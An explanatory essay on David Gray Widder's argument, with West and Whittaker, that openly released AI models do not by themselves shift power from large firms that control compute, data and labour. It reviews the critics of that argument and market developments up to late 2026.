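# David Gray Widder on why "open" AI leaves power with Big Tech

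## Who is David Gray Widder, and what can "open" mean for an AI system?

David Gray Widder is an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin who studies how people build artificial intelligence and who holds power over it. He, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker have argued that releasing an AI model for anyone to download does not by itself spread that power. A handful of companies still own most of what it takes to build large models and run them for millions of users.

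The argument is about "open" AI, meaning AI systems with one or more components that outsiders may inspect, reuse or build on. It is not about the company OpenAI. The word "open" has a good reputation from software, where open projects have a long record of shared work and public scrutiny. Whether open AI deserves the same reputation depends a good deal on what a developer has released.

### From NASA to Texas

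Widder studied computer science at the University of Oregon and then at Carnegie Mellon University, where he took his doctorate. His dissertation was titled "Ethics down the AI supply chain: playing with power". An AI supply chain is the sequence of people and firms whose data, code and models go into a finished AI product, and an engineer near the start of it may never see that product. According to the University of Texas at Austin School of Information's *The iSchool Welcomes Prof. David Gray Widder* (2025), he has conducted more than 110 interviews with software engineers and done fieldwork at NASA, Microsoft and Intel. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech from 2023 to 2025 and took up his post at Texas in December 2025.

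Widder names two themes in his work. The first is "what counts as knowledge, whose knowledge counts" in AI, and how the field might widen its answer. The second is the political and economic role of corporate power and the major funders of research. He does not present himself as neutral, and his University of Texas at Austin School of Information profile page, *David Widder*, mentions his activism against police violence and pervasive surveillance alongside his publications.

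An early study belongs mostly to the first theme. In *Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2021) studied NASA engineers who used a tool that wrote code for them. They used ethnography, in which a researcher spends time among people at work, observing them and asking questions. The tool was deterministic, meaning it followed fixed rules and always gave the same code for the same input. In *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report that Widder's team found 16 factors affecting the engineers' trust. These covered the tool's transparency and ease of use, the social setting and the organisation's procedures.

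Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, place the NASA study among those that draw on John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 model of trust in automation. In that model, the aim is to match people's trust in a system to what it can do, rather than simply to raise trust. People who trust a system too much will misuse it, and people who trust it too little will leave a good tool unused. Baltes and colleagues contrast this with research, some of it by employees of companies that sell coding assistants, that treats a developer's acceptance of suggested code as trust. A developer short of time may accept code that she does not trust, and ethnography is better suited than a usage log to detecting this.

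The study covers one unusual employer, though, and a kind of tool that generative AI has since overtaken. Wang and colleagues warn that the factors may change when the tool is an AI model whose output is harder to predict. They interviewed 17 developers at a large technology company in the summer of 2022, and the responses suggest that developers still want to see inside the tool. One developer said that knowing how the tool worked increased their trust in it. Another wanted a diagram of the whole process, and several could not find the information they needed to judge the tool. All 17 had used GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant whose inner workings users could not examine.

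### The work with West and Whittaker

Widder worked on his second theme with two researchers known for criticising the technology industry. West works at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York that studies the industry's power. Whittaker co-founded the institute after years at Google. When the three wrote their paper, she was president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the encrypted messaging app.

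Widder, West and Whittaker posted *Open (For Business)* in August 2023. They take a political-economy approach, asking who owns the resources behind a technology, who profits from it and who sets its terms. An engineer might instead ask whether a released model works, and a lawyer whether its licence is valid. They start by listing everything needed to create and deploy an AI system, then ask whether anyone can in fact open each item to others. A later version appeared in the journal *Nature* in November 2024 as a Perspective, a format for argued opinion, under the title "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters".

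Widder and colleagues' first finding is that "open" had no agreed definition for AI in 2023, and that companies applied the word to very different offerings, often more as marketing than as technical description. They separate three things openness can provide: transparency (outsiders can inspect the system), reusability (they can reuse it for their own purposes) and extensibility (they can build on it). Examining a system's components separately shows that a release can do well on one of these and badly on another.

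### What there is to open

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. To set them, a developer collects training data, mostly text, and writes code that gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the real continuation and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The code repeats this an enormous number of times, and the developer then saves the weights in a file.

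Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. It needs the weights and some fairly short code, but no training data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller collection of examples, such as legal contracts or medical questions. It can also start from the weights, without the original training data. Training, fine-tuning and inference all need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference takes far less compute for a single answer, but the total grows with every question users ask.

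The licence determines what people may legally do with the files once they have them. A file that anyone can download may still come with conditions on its use.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, whether or not the data and training code are public. People who download it can run it on their own machines, keep their queries private and fine-tune it. If only the weights are public, they cannot see what the model was trained on. When it does well on an exam, they have no sure way to check whether the questions were in the training data, and when it repeats a slur or a falsehood, they cannot trace the source. They also cannot rebuild the model from scratch without the data and training code.

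Ordinary software has no real counterpart to model weights. Programmers write its source code, and anyone who has that code can read the program, change it and produce a working copy. In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) argue that older definitions of open source do not carry over neatly to AI because weights are themselves the product of code and data. Someone can have the weights and alter them but still lack the code and data used to produce them.

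### Free software and open source

The older definitions come from two movements with overlapping practices but different aims. Paris and colleagues recount that in the 1950s, users of commercial computers could generally read their software's source code. By the 1980s, companies were selling programs and keeping the code secret, and the free software movement arose in response. The programmer Richard Stallman set up the Free Software Foundation in 1985 to defend everyone's freedom to run, study, modify and share software. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. The movement saw these freedoms as a way to protect users against corporate interests.

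Those politics put off much of the software industry. Supporters who wanted businesses to adopt the same practices coined the term "open source" to avoid the political associations, and in 1998 they founded the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition and approves licences that meet it. The freedoms stayed largely the same, but supporters now argued that open source produced better software and was compatible with profit. Widder and colleagues treat this split as central in their history because it allowed large companies to benefit from open projects.

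Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a software licence either qualifies as open source or it does not. Software whose code anyone may read but not freely reuse is called "source available". AI developers did not adopt a similar distinction, and used "open" and "open source" almost interchangeably for models that came with restrictions or without their data. Critics call this "openwashing", which means describing a system as open while withholding what people normally expect from the word. Paris and colleagues observe that the charge is hard to prove when there is no agreement on what "open" means. Some restrictions also have a respectable motive. The Open Responsible AI Licences, for instance, permit wide reuse but forbid certain harmful applications, a restriction that the traditional definition of open source would not allow.

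### Degrees of openness

One response is to treat openness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. In 2023, Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, proposed a gradient of release. At the closed end, a developer keeps the system in-house. Next comes staged release, as when OpenAI released larger and larger versions of its GPT-2 model during 2019. After that come hosted access, where people use the model through a website, and access through a programming interface, where their software sends requests to the developer's servers. The next step is to let people download the model. At the open end, the weights, code and data are all public.

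The biggest change along this scale comes when users can download the model. Before that, the developer can alter the model, raise the price or cut off a user at any time, and it sees every query. A downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer does. But a single scale is too simple, because each component of a system can be more or less open independently of the others. Two models that people have called open differ on almost every component.

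| | LLaMA-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta, 2023 | EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, 2021 |
| Largest released version | 70 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights |
| Access to weights | Download after accepting Meta's terms | Free download |
| Licence | Meta's own, with limits on use | MIT, a standard open source licence |
| Training data | Described only in general terms | The Pile, a documented collection |
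| Training code | Not released | Public |

The two models differ widely in transparency. EleutherAI described the Pile source by source, so a researcher could search it for a given book or website. Meta said only that LLaMA-2 was trained on publicly available text and did not list the sources. The models differ less in reuse, since people can download and run both. But Meta required companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when LLaMA-2 launched to get its permission, and it barred everyone from using the model's output to improve a competing language model. Both models can be fine-tuned, but LLaMA-2 was plainly more useful for this because it was far more capable. That mattered more to most developers building a product than a full account of the training data.

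Size also affects what hardware a model needs. At two bytes per weight, a common format, GPT-Neo takes up about 5.4 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card. The largest LLaMA-2 needs 140 gigabytes for its weights alone. GPT-Neo, the more open model, also cost much less to make, but EleutherAI still trained it on chips that Google lent through a research programme.

### The 2024 definition

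The Open Source Initiative began work on a definition for AI in 2022 and published the first version in October 2024. It carries over the four freedoms to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms practical, a developer must release the weights and the code used to train and run the system, on terms that preserve the freedoms. LLaMA-2 does not meet the definition because its licence does not preserve them.

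Training data was the hard part of the definition. Developers must describe the data but do not always have to release it. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and it must include where to find any of the data that is publicly available or on sale. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share.

There is a reasonable case for the exception. A hospital may be able to train a model on patient records but have no right to publish them. Copyright causes similar problems. The Pile, for example, included a large set of pirated books until a Danish anti-piracy group had them taken offline in 2023. If the rule had required developers to release all their data, only models trained on a narrow range of text might have qualified for the label.

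Paris and colleagues report that the lack of a requirement for open data has nonetheless drawn the most criticism. They hold that code and weights, without documentation and training data, do not deliver the freedoms that open source is supposed to provide. The critics seem to be right about the freedom to study. A description of the data may help someone build a similar model, but it does not let anyone check what this model was trained on. "A skilled person" is also a generous standard, since that person would need a data centre to build a large model, and the definition does not deal with compute at all. Publishing the code for ordinary software hands over nearly all of its capability, but Paris and colleagues note that this is not true in AI, because few organisations have the resources to develop a highly capable model even when they know how.

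## Why would open AI leave power with Big Tech?

In *Open (For Business)*, their paper of August 2023, Widder and colleagues argue from four premises:

1. Anyone who wants to build a large AI system from scratch and offer it to the public needs five resources: development frameworks, compute, data, labour and models.
2. A developer can publish some of these, such as code and weights, but doing so does not supply the rest, above all compute and paid labour.
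3. A few large companies own or direct most of what nobody can publish.
4. Those companies have a long record of turning open projects to their own advantage.

They mainly conclude that even the most open AI system cannot, on its own, give the public democratic access to AI or create real competition. They also draw a harsher conclusion from the companies' record, which is that open AI could add to these companies' power unless somebody checks it.

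Widder and his co-authors describe maximal openness as necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field. They add in a footnote that more than one of them doubts that AI can ever be democratised. They take no position on whether openness in AI is good or bad in general, and they credit the most open projects with making some useful auditing possible. To refute their argument, a critic would have to show that openness by itself has weakened the companies' control of the other resources, or that those resources matter less than they suppose. Showing that open models are useful would not be enough.

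The argument covers large, expensive systems only. A hobbyist running a small model on a laptop falls outside it.

### The five resources

| Resource | What a developer can open | What stays scarce | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | All the code | A say in where the project goes | Mainly Meta and Google |
| Compute | Some of the software that drives the chips | Chips, data centres, electricity | Nvidia and the largest cloud companies |
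| Data | Datasets and a record of their sources | The work of cleaning and combining them | Whoever can pay for that work |
| Labour | Instructions to workers and the ratings they give | Wages for thousands of hours of work | AI developers and outsourcing firms |
| Models | Weights, training code, documentation | The means to train the next model | Companies that can afford the training |

Companies have opened frameworks more fully than anything else in the table. A framework is a library of ready-written code for building and training models. The two main ones in 2023 were TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015, and PyTorch, which Meta released in 2017. Meta later moved PyTorch into a foundation but kept paying for the work, and Widder and colleagues found that three of the four lead contributors were Meta employees and the fourth was a former one. Google built TensorFlow to run smoothly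 on its own TPU chips, which customers rent through Google's cloud. Outsiders get good free tools, and the companies benefit because a generation of students learns on those tools and outside models fit easily into the companies' own products.

This control is fairly loose, though. Google could not keep researchers on TensorFlow, and by 2022 most academic papers used PyTorch. Researchers were free to switch, although they switched to another large company's framework.

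Training data is expensive to prepare, even when it is free to download. Common Crawl, a nonprofit's huge archive of web pages, is free to all (Amazon hosts it), but it is full of spam and duplicates. BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration called BigScience, drew on 498 datasets, and its makers had to agree on rules for governing them and filter them partly by hand. Publishing the finished collection spares the next developer much of that work, so openness helps more with data than with compute.

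Opening data can also move value away from the people who supplied it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation, declined to open its language data, arguing that most Māori lack the resources to benefit from open technology while outside companies have plenty. It wrote a licence based on guardianship instead. Widder and colleagues do not conclude that datasets should stay closed, noting that secrecy makes it even harder to find out whose work a company has used.

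Labour rarely comes up in debates about openness. People label data, moderate content and rate a model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the model towards the answers raters prefer. OpenAI hired workers in Kenya for some of this work through the outsourcing firm Sama, and they repeatedly had to read disturbing material for low pay. Outsiders know about this work mostly from journalists and the workers' own organising, and critics seldom count the companies' silence as a lack of openness. Even if a developer published its instructions and the ratings, a competitor that wanted different ratings would still have to pay for them. Developers have since used AI models for some of the rating, which saves on wages but uses more compute.

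Trained models are easy to copy. But whoever trains one from scratch makes what Widder and colleagues call editorial decisions, such as which languages and sources to include and what counts as an acceptable answer. People who start from the finished weights can adjust the results of those decisions but did not take part in them.

### Compute, then and now

The argument is strongest on compute, because a data centre can't be released for anyone to use the way code can. The software used to train models is also partly closed. Most developers train models on Nvidia's chips, called GPUs, through CUDA, a proprietary system that works only with Nvidia hardware. OpenAI released an open source alternative called Triton, but in 2023 that also ran only on Nvidia's GPUs. It now supports chips from Nvidia's rival AMD as well.

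The 2023 paper gives as much weight to inference as to training. It cites an "armchair estimate" that running ChatGPT used more compute each week than all of GPT-4's training, and an analyst's guess that Microsoft would need $4 billion of infrastructure to put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine. Both figures are now out of date, and neither came from a company with access to the real numbers. Spending has grown since. In June 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, projected that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies would reach $770 billion that year and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

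Ownership of AI compute has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. These figures are approximate because the data miss some chips and the method for converting different designs into a common unit is rough. Free models became far more capable over the same period, but the five companies' share still rose. This is consistent with the view that openness alone does not reduce concentration, though it does not show that openness caused the rise.

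Developers also don't have to own chips to use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A newcomer with enough money can do the same. The five owners also compete with one another, so their combined 71% share is far from a monopoly.

The market for the chips is more concentrated. Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). In the quarter to late October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Epoch AI reports that four or five customers accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and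 2026.

Nvidia does have a serious competitor in Google. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* credits Google with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and Google's own TPUs provide about three quarters of that, or nearly a fifth of the world total. So a rival can break Nvidia's hold, but the one that has come closest is another of the companies Widder and colleagues had in mind.

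Compute is also concentrated in two countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The amount of new capacity companies install doubles every nine months, so a university or small country that buys a cluster today will soon own a much smaller share of the total.

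### Four ways to gain from an open project

Widder and colleagues describe four cases in which it made commercial sense for a company to give software away, or to help others do so, though generosity may also have been a motive.

Around the turn of the century, IBM put $1 billion into Linux, the open source operating system. IBM sold computers and services, while competitors such as Microsoft sold operating systems. A good free operating system hurt those competitors and made IBM's products more attractive.

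Google bought Android in 2005 and released it as open source in 2007. Phone makers could use the system freely, which attracted app developers, and the apps attracted buyers. In 2022 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Google and Apple had an effective duopoly in mobile systems. Android's licence had encouraged competition among apps without making it easier for anyone to launch a rival operating system. Google's control came less from the code than from the things around it that Google had not opened, such as its app store. The European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion over the conditions it attached to Android, such as requiring phone makers to install its search app if they wanted the app store.

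In 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, a paid cloud service that imitated the database MongoDB closely enough for customers to switch. MongoDB's chief had already complained that cloud companies captured the value of open source and gave nothing back. MongoDB was itself a business, though, and went on to earn more than $2 billion a year, which makes the case less one-sided. Amazon's advantage was that it had the data centres and customers who already used them.

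The fourth case is Meta's PyTorch. In 2023, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it had become an industry standard and that Meta could readily build outside work into its products because its own systems used PyTorch too.

None of the four cases required deceit, and users benefited from all of them. They are good evidence that openness and corporate power can grow together, but weaker evidence that they usually do, because Widder and his co-authors chose cases to illustrate a pattern and did not survey open source projects at large. Linux also outlasted IBM's reasons for backing it, and no single company controls it today.

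Nvidia's interest in free models resembles IBM's in Linux, since everyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it on. Ahmed (2026), in *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*, says Nvidia wants both a future for open-weight AI and to keep CUDA relevant.

### A small firm with a free model

Suppose a firm of ten people wants to sell an AI assistant for veterinary clinics. It downloads, for free, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, the size of the largest LLaMA-2.

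The firm then needs examples of good answers, so it pays several vets to write and check a few thousand. This may be its largest early cost. The firm owns these examples, and competitors cannot download them.

The next step, fine-tuning, is cheap. Renting eight GPUs for a day at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost the firm $576. Modern methods keep the cost low by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

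Then the clinics start using it. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, and a common data-centre GPU holds 80. Two GPUs would hold the model but leave little room for users' conversations, so the firm rents four. Running continuously, they cost $8,640 a month. If demand grows and the firm needs ten copies of the model running at once, it pays $86,400 a month, or just over $1 million a year. The firm can shrink the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and fit each copy on one GPU. Ten copies would still cost $21,600 a month, about 37 times the one-time cost of the fine-tuning.

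Most of that money goes to whoever owns the chips, and part of it has already gone to Nvidia. This is what Widder and colleagues mean when they call fine-tuned products "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The AI Now Institute, where West works, likewise argued in 2025 that customers pay the cloud companies for every answer, whichever model produces it. It argued that the cloud companies would also gain if models became more efficient, because cheaper answers would lead to more use. It still thought so after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model trained with unusually little compute.

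The firm could avoid the largest clouds by renting GPUs from a smaller company such as CoreWeave. But the AI Now Institute found that CoreWeave was deep in debt, had Nvidia as an investor, and depended on large customers, including Microsoft. The firm could also buy its own machines, which makes sense if demand is steady but is risky otherwise.

The firm still has some power of its own. It can change how the assistant answers, keep the clinics' records on machines it controls and set its own price. If its cloud provider raises prices, the firm can move the weights to another provider. A competitor that uses a closed model through the developer's servers has none of this protection. "Barnacle" understates that difference, because the firm doesn't have to depend on any one company's permission, even though it still needs compute from someone.

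A firm that uses an open model cannot change the choices made in the original training or make the next version. If the developer stops releasing weights, the firm keeps a model that slowly falls behind newer ones.

The developer may gain as well. Widder and colleagues describe fine-tuning as free product development for the companies that supply the models. Their example is the original LLaMA, which Meta shared with selected researchers in early 2023. Somebody leaked it within about a week, and programmers began to improve it. In a memo that also leaked, a Google engineer wrote that Meta had "garnered an entire planet's worth of free labor", because it could put the improvements straight into its own products. Meta benefits in this way when people publish their work. If the veterinary firm keeps its tuned weights and examples to itself, Meta learns little beyond the fact that vets will pay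 for an assistant.

Finally, the firm has to find customers. The paper's five resources don't include distribution, which the AI Now Institute emphasizes. Microsoft can add an assistant to office software that businesses already use, and Google can put one at the top of its search results. On the day in January 2025 when DeepSeek's release knocked nearly 17% off Nvidia's share price, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Cheap models seem to help companies that already have customers. A specialist product for vets may avoid competing with these companies for a while, but a general writing assistant probably would not.

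### The *Nature* article and the remedies

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) keep the core of the argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, the version published in *Nature* on 28 November 2024 (volume 635, pages 827 to 833). They again go through the five resources, and they argue that loose claims about open AI, often based on assumptions borrowed from open source software, distract from how concentrated the industry is. In the policy debate, they criticize both those who present openness as good for innovation and democracy and those who present it as a danger.

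Widder and colleagues' central finding is that "openness alone does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". They add that powerful actors frequently talk about openness in ways that make the concentration worse. The ownership of compute supports the first claim quite directly. The second is much harder to show, because one would need to trace a law or a market outcome back to the talk.

The 2023 paper discusses remedies only briefly. Widder and colleagues want alternatives to corporate infrastructure, more varied methods in AI research, and systems that put public needs ahead of commercial ones. They think regulation could support such work, and they cite the US Environmental Protection Agency's grants to community science projects as an example of public funding. They also object to a proposal to spare open AI from antitrust scrutiny, partly because the proposal's definition of "open"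 would include nearly every model that a company offers through a programming interface.

Public infrastructure is hard to build. The three observe that publicly funded computing for AI usually means a contract with one of the same large cloud companies. They cite one exception, Jean Zay, a supercomputer that Hewlett Packard Enterprise built for the French government and that BigScience used to train BLOOM. Such a machine can give researchers a model they understand from the data up. Serving that model to hundreds of millions of people would be much harder when private companies are spending $770 billion a year. Rules on how the owners of compute treat their customers might have a wider effect for less money, but the paper does not set any out.

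## Does the argument hold against its critics and the record since?

Widder, West and Whittaker wrote their 2023 paper in response to a lobbying campaign. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, the loudest calls to exempt open source AI came from large technology companies, which openness would in theory threaten. The three therefore examined the main claims in the debate. Supporters say openness makes AI safer, spreads power and drives innovation, while opponents say it equips people who mean harm.

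### The campaign over the EU AI Act

LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, led the public case against the draft Act, warning in an open letter that it would stifle innovation. LAION objected to requirements such as assessing the risks of systems in sensitive uses and documenting how models reach decisions. Google told the EU that the Act would discourage open collaboration. The head of GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, and a trade group representing IBM and Oracle made similar arguments.

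Widder and colleagues attribute this to the companies' interests. GitHub needs a steady supply of open projects, which also serve as training data for Microsoft's coding assistant. OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, opposed licences and audits for existing models but wanted rules for much more capable ones. Microsoft could gain from both positions. These motives are plausible, but they don't show that the companies' positions are wrong.

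The campaign got part of what it wanted in the final Act, adopted in 2024. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for the firms that build on the model. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, so it is of limited use to a large company releasing its best work. The computer scientist Zeerak Talat warned in 2023 that an exemption could shift compliance work onto small firms that fine-tune other people's models. That worry looks justified, since those firms lose a right to documentation they may need.

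### Scrutiny and the Heartbleed flaw

LAION argued that open models are safer because researchers and authorities can test them, find risks and develop countermeasures. Widder and colleagues agreed in general but found it odd that LAION opposed rules requiring much of the documentation auditors would need. They also doubted that anyone would do the auditing, citing the Heartbleed bug as an example.

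Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the open source software that encrypted traffic for about two-thirds of the world's websites. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not verify. An attacker could send a single letter, claim that it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords. The code was public, yet the flaw went unreported for about two years, until 2014. OpenSSL was receiving only $2,000 a year in donations. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others then gave $300,000 each to maintain it.

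The example shows that somebody has to pay for scrutiny. It is weaker evidence against openness, because closed programs have flaws like this too, and outsiders could at least inspect the repair. AI models are harder to check, since nobody can predict a model's behaviour just by reading its code and data, so an auditor has to run it many times. Open weights help a good deal, because the auditor can test a fixed copy without the developer's permission. Mia Lykou Lund, an intern at the Open Source Initiative, complains in *Preserving Open Values in artificial intelligence* that Widder and colleagues play down transparency, and she seems to be right on this point.

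Most "open" releases are still only partly open. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, examined 16 notable releases for its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Misuse, and OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its staff to publish their papers and code. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, fearing people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. By June a graduate student had reproduced it, and in August a group at Brown University published its own copy. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then it had also set up a for-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

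When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong", and argued that models would eventually make it easy to do great harm. OpenAI has since partly reversed that policy. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the company's open-weight gpt-oss among the key releases of August 2025.

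Widder and colleagues accept that the fear of misuse is justified, because fine-tuning is cheap and fairly easy. But they ask why a downloaded model should be more dangerous than a similar one rented from Microsoft or Google. They add that concentration is also dangerous, because a few rivals release products too early.

A company can cut off anyone who misuses a model it hosts, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. How much this matters depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model matched the cyber scores leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which gives defenders with access to closed models about half a year's warning.

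The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026 by removing cyberattack material from the training data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but this was still far above its predecessor's 33%. The removal is also an example of what Widder and colleagues call editorial decisions, because Moonshot chose what would be built into every user's copy. Governments have mostly left such choices to developers, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

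### The deepfake study

Widder had already studied an open project whose users could do serious harm. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people who built, supported or used an open source deepfake program, which makes videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. They also observed the project's chat rooms and its work on GitHub. They deliberately chose an extreme case, as an earlier study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were nonconsensual pornography. They picked this project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics.

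The leaders said the program was for ethical uses only, and they banned people who asked for help with pornography. Most participants thought they could do little more. They appealed to Freedom 0, the free software movement's name for the right to run a program for any purpose. One leader, who had helped choose the licence, lamented that it left him no control over users. Many thought a filter for nude images was pointless because anyone could delete it from the code, or copy the project and start a version with no rules.

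Others said deepfakes were coming whether or not they took part. One compared the project to a paint manufacturer, which nobody blames for an offensive painting. A leader who used crash reports to fix bugs tried not to look at the evidence of pornographic use that sometimes appeared in them. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke, who started a movement for licences that forbid harmful uses, has asked whether such arguments are "comforting fictions".

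Public code did help people find faults in the software. One participant recalled a closed deepfake app whose maker had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it. Someone might well have noticed the miner if the code had been open. But a deepfake program with no faults can still produce an abusive video, and its code contains no record of who made one. Openness also made the program easier for abusers to copy and learn from. Open-weight models have the same weakness, since publishing the weights doesn't reveal how people use them.

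Widder doesn't think developers are as helpless as most of the eleven participants believed. In Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, he argues that a restriction is worth having even if a skilled user can remove it, because it makes harm less frequent. One participant agreed, because people who want such pornography mostly want the result and have little interest in how the software works.

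The project's leaders also responded to outside pressure, issuing public statements and a code of conduct after Google dropped the project from its search results and GitHub put it behind a login page. Two Big Tech platforms had provided a check that the open community lacked. The interviews covered only eleven volunteers, all men, who can't represent open source in general, and what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do.

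### Concentration and innovation

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a careful case that openness can check concentration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to Congress that the government license powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that licensing would favour a few similar models, so many products would share the same faults, and that open models would preserve variety.

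Widder and colleagues answer that AI is already homogeneous, because a few companies own the infrastructure and strongly influence academic research. If everyone relied on a handful of open models, they would share those models' faults too. This is a good reply to anyone who expects openness to end concentration, but it does not address the narrower point that licensing could make things worse.

On innovation, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo observed that people could now customise an existing model in a few hours on a mid-priced laptop. Widder and colleagues concede this, but object that it doesn't change the industry's business models or give more say to the people on whom others use AI. Their objection seems right, but it holds innovation to a standard that few inventions would meet. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava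 plants with a small model that runs on a phone without a signal. The farmers benefit even though Google's position is unchanged.

Several advocates of openness accept most of the paper's diagnosis. Open Future, a European group that works on shared digital resources, invited the three authors to discuss the paper. In *AI and the Commons* (2024), the group agrees that openness is no cure but wants to preserve it, because it can challenge power as well as concentrate it. The group asks the EU to pay for public compute and trustworthy shared datasets. An essay published by the AI Now Institute adds tougher antitrust enforcement and conditions on public funding. Lund blames the companies' wealth and the lack of regulation, which she regards as political problems rather than faults of open source.

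These critics differ from Widder and his coauthors mainly in emphasis, since all of them think openness needs help from public policy. Mozilla describes a working example of such help, a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

### What has changed since 2023

Open-weight models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of each major open model's weights and the earlier release of the first closed model with an equal or better score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open model had appeared. The closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with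 models they kept private.

Moonshot and DeepSeek are much smaller than Google or Microsoft but train their own models, which counts against part of the 2023 argument. Widder and colleagues wrote that, with very few exceptions, only large technology companies could create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. They also described most open development as fine-tuning of those companies' models.

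Competition from open models is also real. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that the best open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had taken Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. Fireworks, an independent company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice what customers had sent through OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March. If customers can get nearly the same quality for much less money, the leading developers will find it harder to keep their prices up.

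So far, though, most of the money has gone to closed models. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research that found closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Those figures predate the strong open models of the summer. Mozilla found that in August eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. But OpenRouter's users like to shop around, so they are a poor guide to the whole market.

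The point about compute has held up best. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At two bytes each, they take up 5,600 gigabytes, or 70 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that a small firm might rent. Even at a quarter of that size, they would need 18. Smaller models are available, but in Mozilla's comparison the best one that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below the leader. Of the 1,411 developers Mozilla surveyed, 27% named the cost of compute or infrastructure as an obstacle to using open models, making it the most common obstacle, while 17% complained about the models' performance.

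Some of the other changes have shifted power between large companies without spreading it much beyond them. By Raschka's account, the leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on 3 December. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute.

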